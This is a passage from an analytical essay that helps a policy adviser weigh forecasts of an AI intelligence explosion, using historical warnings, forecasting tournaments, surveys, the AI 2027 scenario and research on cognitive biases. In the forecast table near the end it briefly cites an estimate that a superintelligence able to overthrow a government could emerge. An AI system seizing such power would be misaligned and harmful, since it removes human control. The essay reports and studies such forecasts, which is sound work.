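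In January 1939 Szilard learned that Otto Hahn, in Berlin, had found that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. Nobody yet knew whether the split released enough new neutrons to keep the process going. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the matter secret, but Enrico Fermi, a leading expert on neutrons, replied "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, which he put at 10 percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

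Rabi objected to treating a 10 percent chance as zero when the stakes were so high, though he didn't dispute the figure itself. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

They soon had better evidence. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon. Fermi's group found them with a different experiment, and so did Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. In about ten weeks, the abandoned idea had gained support from three separate teams.

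This still didn't prove that a bomb or even a reactor would work. As Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, physicists didn't yet know whether a chain reaction in uranium was possible, or in which of its three isotopes, or forms with different atomic masses. Fermi and Szilard thought a mixture of uranium and water would work until the visiting physicist George Placzek showed them they were wrong. In July Szilard calculated that graphite looked much more promising than water.

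Albert Einstein then signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. It reached Roosevelt in October, and he appointed a committee, which met on the 21st. The army's representative told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. The committee promised $6,000, which arrived the following spring. Szilard writes that between the end of June 1939 and that spring, nobody in the United States was running an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

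In June 1940 the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, dissolved a group of technical advisers at the group's first meeting. He feared a congressional investigation if the government spent heavily on the advice of recent immigrants and a chain reaction then proved impossible. The official history, in the chapter reproduced as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, confirms that in the summer of 1940 nobody could yet tell whether one was possible. The committee's error was to leave this uncertainty in place when a few thousand dollars could have reduced it.

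Britain moved faster. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made of the rare isotope uranium-235 would need kilograms of material rather than tons. The government set up the MAUD Committee to check their work. Its members began as sceptics, spent more than a year on experiments and calculations, and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready by the end of 1943. Briggs received the British findings but left them in his safe. Other scientists got them to Roosevelt, who approved a much larger effort in October.

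By then Fermi's team was measuring the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction sustains itself when this factor reaches 1. An early arrangement of uranium and graphite gave about 0.87. Purer materials and a better layout raised the figure, and the first reactor passed 1 in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

The condition has the same form as the one for r, and in both cases a small change near 1 matters far more than a large change elsewhere. But Fermi could measure his factor in a pile too weak to run by itself, then improve the pile and measure again, while AI researchers have no comparable way to measure r.

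### Two warnings that failed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He could point to programs he had helped write that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, but those were small, well-defined problems. He had no measurement to show that the same methods would extend to a nurse's or a mechanic's work, or how quickly. In 1985 machines could do very little of either.

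The fear of self-replicating nanomachines had a different weakness. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves and, if they escaped control, consume living things. This scenario became known as "grey goo". The arithmetic of doubling was sound, and bacteria prove that tiny things can replicate. By the early 2000s the fear had become a public controversy.

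In *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering examined the warning that self-replicating nanomachines could spread out of control. They found no evidence that anyone would be able to build such machines in the foreseeable future, and directed regulators towards a more immediate problem, the possible toxicity of manufactured nanoparticles. No such machine has appeared since. Their assessment is a good model for dismissing a warning because they examined the proposed mechanism, identified the missing step and said which related risk deserved attention instead.

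### What an outsider could have checked

The table compares the three warnings using only what people knew at the time.

| | Chain reaction, March 1939 | Simon's forecast, 1965 | Nanomachines, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Neutrons multiply, with an exact condition | Programs extend from puzzles to all work | Machines copy themselves |
| Missing step | Enough neutrons to continue, in a practical material | Nearly all kinds of work | A way to build the first machine |
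| Early test | Cheap and quick | None proposed for work in general | None available |
| Latest results | Three teams found neutrons | Success on narrow problems | No working replicator |

The eminence of the person giving a warning was a poor guide to its merit. Simon was at least as eminent as Szilard, who had no university post when he ran the decisive experiment. Vividness was also a poor guide, since grey goo was easier to picture than a neutron count. The chain reaction warning stood apart in March 1939 because it rested on a specific claim that a cheap experiment could have refuted but instead supported. Before Hahn's discovery, the claim was just as specific but lacked that support, and the warning looked little stronger than the one about nanomachines. Judgments about a warning should therefore be dated, and someone has to revisit them when the evidence about the missing step changes.

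By these marks, the warning of an intelligence explosion is stronger, as of late 2026, than either failed warning was. It has a stated mechanism and a numerical condition, and AI already does part of the research that the mechanism requires. But estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and there is no result comparable to the one from that afternoon in March 1939. The closest parallel is perhaps the chain reaction in the weeks after Hahn's discovery, when the process was real but its strength was unknown. Three well-known cases can suggest what to ask, but they can't prove that these are the right marks.

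### Counting only one kind of prophet

People who want governments to act tend to cite Szilard, and those who don't want that tend to cite Simon. Each side's examples can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose 100 people warn of a drastic new technology, five are right, and experts dismiss 90 percent of the sound warnings and 80 percent of the unsound ones.

| | Sound warnings | Unsound warnings |
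|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 95 |
| Experts dismiss | 4.5 | 76 |
| A early test supports | 4 | 3.8 |

Only 5.6 percent of the dismissed warnings are sound, barely more than the 5 percent among all warnings, so dismissal is almost no evidence that a warning is right. A book about neglected prophets would suggest otherwise, because it would draw only on the 4.5 sound warnings that were dismissed. A book about false alarms would draw on the 76 unsound ones that were dismissed and suggest that nobody need listen to warnings, but it would offer no way to find the five sound ones. The early test in the last row is a much better guide. If it supports 80 percent of the sound warnings and 4 percent of the unsound ones, a warning that passes has about an even chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any proposed sign of a good warning. The sign has to be more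 common among sound warnings than among unsound ones, and checking that requires a list of each.

Real records make the count harder because people forget most failed warnings, unless someone famous made them, and a warning that leads to prevention can look like a false alarm afterwards. An adviser can reduce these problems by setting the rules before looking at the outcomes. That means choosing a field and a period, including every warning that meets a written definition, and recording the evidence available when each was made. If a slight change in which warnings are counted moves the result from 5 percent to 50, the adviser should give the minister both figures and explain the difference.

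## Weighing what forecasters and experts predict

When precedents conflict, an adviser can turn to people who have a record of good forecasts or know AI well. No one has a record of forecasting intelligence explosions, because there has never been one, but many of these people have a record on related questions, such as when AI would pass a certain test. The value of that record depends on what the related question has in common with the minister's question.

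### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting short-range questions, and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later argued in mixed teams.

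By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high. Months of argument had barely changed either group's forecasts, which puzzled the organisers.

One likely reason is that forecasters in 2022 could get no feedback on a question about 2100. The groups also seem to have reasoned from different starting points: superforecasters usually start with a base rate, which is low here because humanity has never gone extinct, while people who worry about AI usually start with a mechanism that could lead to catastrophe. More facts about AI don't settle which starting point is better. In a 2023 follow-up, the institute had sceptics and worried participants examine each other's reasons for eight weeks. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential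 catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the worried participants' was 20 percent.

None of these figures is a forecast of an intelligence explosion. Someone could expect one and still think extinction very unlikely, so an adviser who quotes 0.38 percent as the superforecasters' view of sudden superintelligence is misreporting their estimate for extinction.

### How the short-term questions came out

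By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
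| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer on all four rows, but they too gave each result less than an even chance. They gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that would be fair only if the rows were separate tests. All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Treated as a single test, they favour the experts by perhaps 2.5 to 1.

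The experts also tended to expect rapid change where it didn't happen. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the cost of green hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general, and AI did advance quickly.

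Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Anyone who commissions a forecast should therefore ask for the trend line too. But the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule can predict that a trend will steepen.

### A panel that forecasts every month

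The institute's newer project collects forecasts monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median forecast that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems was 60 percent by 2040 and 10 percent for 2027. These are famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026 and, as Williams recounts, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude followed in November.

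In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compares other forecasts with events. He expected the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, to reach 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

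Todd attributes his own errors to two habits. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts between the old trend and the new one, so they were bound to be too low if the new trend held. He also treated equal point gains on tests as equally hard. On the curve these scores tend to follow, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent.

The panel was still underestimating AI progress in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on 20 April, when the best result on METR's 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the best result to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. By Todd's account, a model had reached three hours by the end of April, before the survey closed.

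The order of the groups' forecasts had also changed. The median superforecaster now expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Yet if the horizon starts at three hours in April 2026 and doubles every seven months, the slower of the two rates METR has measured, it will pass eight hours around February 2027.

Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did in 2022, though superforecasters may be doing better now, and both groups have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. That is a good reason to move their forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens after AI research is automated. A forecaster could underestimate AI's score on every mathematics test and still be right that limits on experiments or chips, or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, will prevent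 an intelligence explosion.

### What AI researchers say, and how the question was put to them

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the largest survey of its kind. They asked some of these respondents how likely the intelligence explosion argument was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could, in less than five years, make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster".

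Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reports that 53 percent of respondents thought an explosion at least 50 percent likely. That overstates the result in two ways. Respondents rated the argument for an explosion by choosing a band of probability, and the 53 percent seems to include everyone who chose "about even chance", which ran from 41 to 60 percent, even those who thought the argument slightly more likely wrong than right. The argument is also conditional on AI doing nearly all research. If an official gives a 50 percent chance that this happens by 2035, and a 50 percent chance that the argument holds if it does, the chance of an explosion beginning by then is 25 percent.

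In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), other respondents saw one of two different versions of the question. Both groups assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. One group estimated the probability that global technological progress would then become dramatically faster, for example tenfold. Their median answer was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. The other group estimated the probability of machines vastly better than humans at all professions, and their medians for the same periods were 10 and 60 percent. A campaigner could truthfully report that most AI researchers take the explosion argument seriously, and a sceptic could report that the typical researcher sees only a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

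Wording changed the dates even more. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. AI Impacts notes that the 2116 date was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years after the first. Perhaps "occupation" made people think of nurses and judges, while "task" made them think of things computers already do. Whatever the reason, the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast before the survey.

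Even a single date depends on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that to turn these into one curve, analysts must judge how to fit a distribution to each person's answers and then how to combine the distributions. For instance, if three researchers name 2030, 2050 and 2150, their median is 2050 but their average is about 2077.

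Later surveys have not settled much. Todd reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, which was 28 years too late. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, from July 2026, found foreign-policy experts divided over what frontier AI will be able to do by 2035, although almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep up. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A minister can learn from this what researchers want, but some may want it because they expect an intelligence explosion, and others because of harms that could occur without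 one.

### "AI 2027"

In the best-known forecast of a sudden shift, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story of how an AI company might automate its coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. They drew on trends, war games, comments from experts and experience at OpenAI. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. The published version, from April 2025, has two endings, one in which the companies race and one in which they slow down. US Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it, though his interest is not evidence of its accuracy.

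AI 2027 was set in its authors' modal year, the one they thought most likely, and their medians were somewhat later. Many readers took 2027 as the central forecast. If someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the mode even though the odds are four to one against it.

The sharpest technical criticism came from a physicist who blogs as titotal. One of the models behind the scenario assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon might take 10 percent less time than the last. At that rate, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. The model therefore predicted enormous abilities within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start, and its result depended mostly on the choice of curve. The critic also found that a graph the forecasters had shared didn't match their model. Others objected to the format because a detailed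 story can feel more probable than the vague claim it illustrates, even though every added detail makes it less probable.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) accepts some of this criticism, calling reliance on time horizons a method with "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, and reasonable people disagree enough about the shape of the curve to reach vastly different dates. Lifland and his coauthors now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

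Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that by the end of 2025 measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to 75 percent when more data came in. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on coding time horizons was at 66 percent of the pace predicted by the faulty graph, but 104 percent of the pace predicted by a corrected central curve.

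At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Being off by a year or two would be a good result for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction. But the grading covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI is supposed to take over the research, so it has not tested the predicted explosion.

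The authors' own dates have moved in both directions since publication.

| Date of forecast | What they were forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | Most likely year 2027, medians later |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland earlier by a similar amount |
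| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | All of them expect it in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change to faster growth in time horizons and to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. The November change was larger and came mostly from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large at under 4 percent.

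Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model for giving what happened only a 4 percent chance, though they can't say which part of it failed. There is some reason to doubt the measurement too. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by Lifland and colleagues' method implies that AI contributed a speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.4 times. If the true figure were at the low end, their August forecasts would have needed much less revision.

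### Opinion in November 2026

Several prominent people revised their views in the two weeks after METR's report appeared on 5 November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that AI was less useful than it looked because it couldn't learn on the job, and earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

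Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In about two years, AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, without being able to ask deep new questions. That inability matters a great deal to mathematicians, because they want understanding. AI companies mostly want recipes that work, whether or not anyone understands why, so tireless work on well-defined problems should be worth even more in AI research. This is a good argument that AI can soon do more of the research. It is a weaker argument that the research will go quickly, because new training recipes, unlike proofs, may need long experiments to test.

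In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", puts it above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips and data, could drive progress through many orders of magnitude before it stalled. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak to justify high confidence, which fits the uncertain estimates of r.

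Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he also gives a 20% chance of an explosion in the next two years. If an explosion would soon lead to full automation, these numbers put 20 percentage points of probability in the next two years and only about 30 in the twelve years after that. So although he considers an early explosion unlikely, his forecast puts more risk per year, on average, in the next two years than in the following twelve. An official who heard only the median date might miss this and conclude that he sees no urgency.

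| Who | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| The "AI 2027" group | AI that can do all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35 to 65% |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |

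The last figure comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano, who proposed the economic test for a slow takeoff in 2018 and recently joined OpenAI's board, was speaking for himself. The rows can't simply be averaged because they concern different events and dates, and some apply only if no government or company intervenes.

On 19 November, Croxton (2026) wrote in Defense One, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Christiano and the "AI 2027" group do say that. But "may arrive as soon as" gives the early end of a forecast, and the phrase fits a forecaster who puts the chance at 5 percent as well as one who puts it at 60. A minister's office that sees such a headline should ask what exact event is being forecast, how probable it is, and by what date the forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance it will have happened.

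### What the builders know and what they want

People inside AI companies see unreleased models, internal research results and spending plans. But they also own shares, need investors and chose their jobs partly because they believed AI would matter. Herbert Simon's failed forecast of 1965 shows that AI researchers can overrate their own field even without a financial stake in it.

Company leaders' recent record is better than their reputation. In Todd's scoring, they were almost the only group that erred on the optimistic side, and not by much. Someone who heard them say "six months" and assumed six to eighteen would have done well. By the same rule, a promise of automated research in one year means one to three years. But the rule is based on only 18 months of unusually rapid progress and would have failed badly in a slower period.

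Working for an AI company doesn't predict people's views as reliably as the charge of hype implies. Erdil works for a leading AI company and is more doubtful than Kokotajlo, who left one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond human control and asks the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing it. People who only wanted to sell more AI would be unlikely to ask for such tools. Still, claims that AI could transform the world can attract investors, and a limit on all companies could protect today's leaders from new competitors. Signing was also voluntary, so the number of signatories doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

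AI developers are probably both better informed than outsiders and self-interested, so how far to trust them depends on the claim. They are most credible on facts that outsiders could later check, such as how much of the research AI does, and least credible on whether their own product will transform the world. METR's visit to Anthropic was valuable because it let people without shares in the company look at some of the same evidence.

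### Good records and changes of mind

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The accurate forecasters were about as worried as the inaccurate ones, so choosing the forecasters with the best recent scores would not have helped anyone decide which view of the long run to trust.

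A good record can be weak evidence here. Suppose one forecaster says every year that AI progress will continue at its present pace, and another says there is a 10 percent chance each year that it will become ten times faster. If five years pass without such a jump, the first has a perfect record. But the second gave that outcome a 59 percent chance, so it was only 1.7 times as likely on the first forecaster's view. Anyone who began by thinking the two equally credible should still give the second about a 37 percent chance of being right.

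The prominent forecast revisions of November 2026 overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a trend than it would be if they were independent. The "AI 2027" group and Patel both relied on METR's report. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", for working with him on significant parts of his essay. If METR's estimate turned out to be too high, several of these forecasts would have to move back together.

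Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He suspects that many of the revisions come from people catching up with evidence that had been public for months. If so, a burst of revisions is better evidence of when people were paying attention than of any sudden change in AI.

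A reversal is most useful when the forecaster said beforehand what would cause one. Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish their model, its settings and their dates every few months, so an outsider can see what changed the forecast and by how much. A minister can ask any adviser who predicts a date what result in the next six months would shift it by two years, and in which direction.

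## Recognising why people dismiss sudden change in advance

Unlike a forecaster, someone who dismisses an intelligence explosion without examining it has no estimate to revise if they turn out to be wrong. Psychologists have found several habits of mind that could lead to such a dismissal. Their studies were about investments, epidemics and emergencies, so an adviser has to ask how far each habit applies to AI.

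### A preference for what is already in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, students had to choose among four investments for money inherited from a great-uncle. Some read only that they had inherited a sum of money. Others read that the uncle had already put much of it into one of the four investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing.

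When no investment was in place, 32 percent chose municipal bonds. When the uncle already held the bonds, 47 percent kept them, and when he held something else, 21 percent switched to them. From all the questions combined, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if half the students would choose an option under neutral wording, about 59 percent would choose it when it was the status quo. Individual comparisons were noisier, and only 31 of 54 met a lenient standard of statistical significance.

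The finding has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) registered their plans in advance and repeated four of the scenarios with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found strong support for the bias in three scenarios, including the investments, and little in the fourth, a choice of car colour.

In another of the 1988 questions, which is closer to a minister's situation, students running an airline leased aircraft for one year, then received a new economic forecast and leased for the next. Changing the fleet cost nothing. When the first forecast was bad, 43 percent chose the large fleet, but when a bad forecast followed a good one, 57 percent did. The groups had only 23 and 28 students, but the result suggests that a government that set its AI policy when progress looked slow may keep that policy after its own forecast has changed.

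These experiments measured choices, not estimates of how likely a change was, so they give no direct reason to think that officials underrate the chance of an intelligence explosion. A question about dividing water during a drought is more relevant, because students had to answer with a quantity. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the commissioner had given it 300,000. Benjamin Todd's habit of setting AI forecasts between the old trend and the new one looks like the same pull towards an earlier figure. But forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that assumed no change, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to expect too little change.

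Keeping a policy can also be sensible because, as Xiao and colleagues note, switching is expensive, its results are uncertain, and an arrangement that has worked may go on working. The experiments removed the switching costs, which a real government can't do. But it can copy the neutral version of the questionnaire by asking officials to rank the policy options from a list that doesn't mark the current one.

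### Growth that looks slow until late

Exponential growth bias concerns prediction, so it bears more directly on AI. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series of numbers and asked them to continue them by intuition. Two-thirds of the participants often gave answers below a tenth of the correct value.

The coronavirus pandemic allowed a test on something people cared about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, conducted in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of known US cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7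 percent. Complacency about the virus can't alone explain this error, since they overestimated the earlier case counts.

In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Five doublings multiply the number by 32, whereas adding the first three days' increase five times multiplies it by only 6. Participants who worked forward in three-day steps gave final estimates 173 percent higher than participants who estimated the final number directly. They were also more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. In the second study, a three-sentence warning about the bias had a similar effect on opinion. If the steps and the warning had no effect on opinion, differences this large would arise by chance about one time in forty or fifty in each study, so the evidence on opinion is moderate.

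Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and Exponential Growth*, found that even highly educated people who knew about the bias underestimated exponential growth. Participants also greatly underestimated the benefit of slowing growth, though less so when the question gave doubling times. The same error could distort decisions about AI. If a capability grows tenfold a year, it is 100 times larger after two years. At fivefold a year, it is 25 times larger, so halving the yearly multiple cuts the result by three-quarters.

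The Forecasting Research Institute's survey from the spring of 2026 suggests that people who doubt rapid AI progress often do allow for compounding growth, and that their mistake, if it is one, is assuming too slow a rate. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to at least double by the end of the year. Extending the previous eight months in a straight line would have given a smaller increase.

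Their longer-term forecasts look odder. At the pace they expected for 2026, even linear growth would pass eight hours by about the spring of 2029, but the median expert forecast 2030 and the public 2037. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, but many respondents seem to have expected progress to slow. Addressing that doubt requires evidence on whether AI progress is about to slow, rather than a lesson on compound growth.

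Zacks, in *Reading the pandemic data*, warned that straight-line thinking could lead people to misjudge dangerously when a pandemic would reach a critical level. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that exponential growth will continue. The United States had about 200,000 known COVID-19 cases at the end of March 2020, and doubling every three days would have produced about 205 million by the end of April. The actual number was about one million, partly because people changed their behaviour. Someone who has learned to distrust straight-line forecasts still has to ask how long exponential growth will last.

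### Disbelief in disasters

Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual despite a warning. The evidence for it is looser than for the other biases, because researchers can't stage a disaster and mostly have to interview survivors. Thomas Drabek and Keith Boggs interviewed families who had left their homes during a 1965 flood in Denver. The families usually reacted to the warning with disbelief at first, whoever gave it, and many then looked for confirmation.

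Looking for confirmation is reasonable and becomes dangerous only if the flood arrives first. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the Denver families knew what a flood was and could look at the river, while nobody has seen an intelligence explosion and there is no agreement on what its first week would look like.

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both worked on the White House National Security Council, wrote about that kind of case in *Warnings* (2017). They studied experts whose warnings officials had ignored, including before Hurricane Katrina and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They call one recurring obstacle "initial occurrence syndrome", meaning that officials reject a warning because the event has never happened before.

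How much it matters that something has never happened depends on how often it could have happened. If a valley has had the same river and rainfall for 200 years without a flood, floods there are probably rare. But an intelligence explosion requires AI that can do most of the work of AI research, which has never existed, so centuries without an explosion are almost no evidence of what would happen once it did. This answers the objection that an intelligence explosion has never happened, but it doesn't support the idea that one will, because the same argument applies to self-replicating nanomachines.

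Clarke and Eddy's main cases are also warnings that came true, so their book can't show how often officials were right to ignore one. They then examined warnings whose outcomes were still unknown, including Yudkowsky's about AI. Eddy has since sided with Yudkowsky. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, by Nate Soares, quotes Eddy's endorsement ("This is our warning") of the book Soares and Yudkowsky wrote together.

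### Waiting for someone else to move

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported it. Only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors told to look unconcerned. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

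If three students each independently had a 75 percent chance of acting, at least one would have acted in about 98 percent of groups. Someone did in three groups out of eight. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their own worry, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Other people's calm is often real evidence of safety, but here the people who seemed calm were also watching one another.

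Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a second experiment from the same year, in which students heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Students who believed that more people were listening took longer to get help. They couldn't see or hear how the others reacted, so Latané and Darley attributed much of the delay to diffusion of responsibility, the assumption that someone else will act. In 48 of the 56 comparisons in a 1981 review, people helped more often when they were alone. About 75 percent helped when alone, and fewer than 53 percent did in groups.

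Later work found that danger can weaken the bystander effect. The British Psychological Society described an experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 percent of participants sitting alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those with company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) then reviewed the research on dangerous and non-dangerous emergencies. Later papers summarise that review differently. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reports that the effect is weaker when people perceive danger, while *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that it disappears and can even reverse. The second paper also cites street-camera footage from three countries,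 in which somebody intervened in nine out of ten violent incidents.

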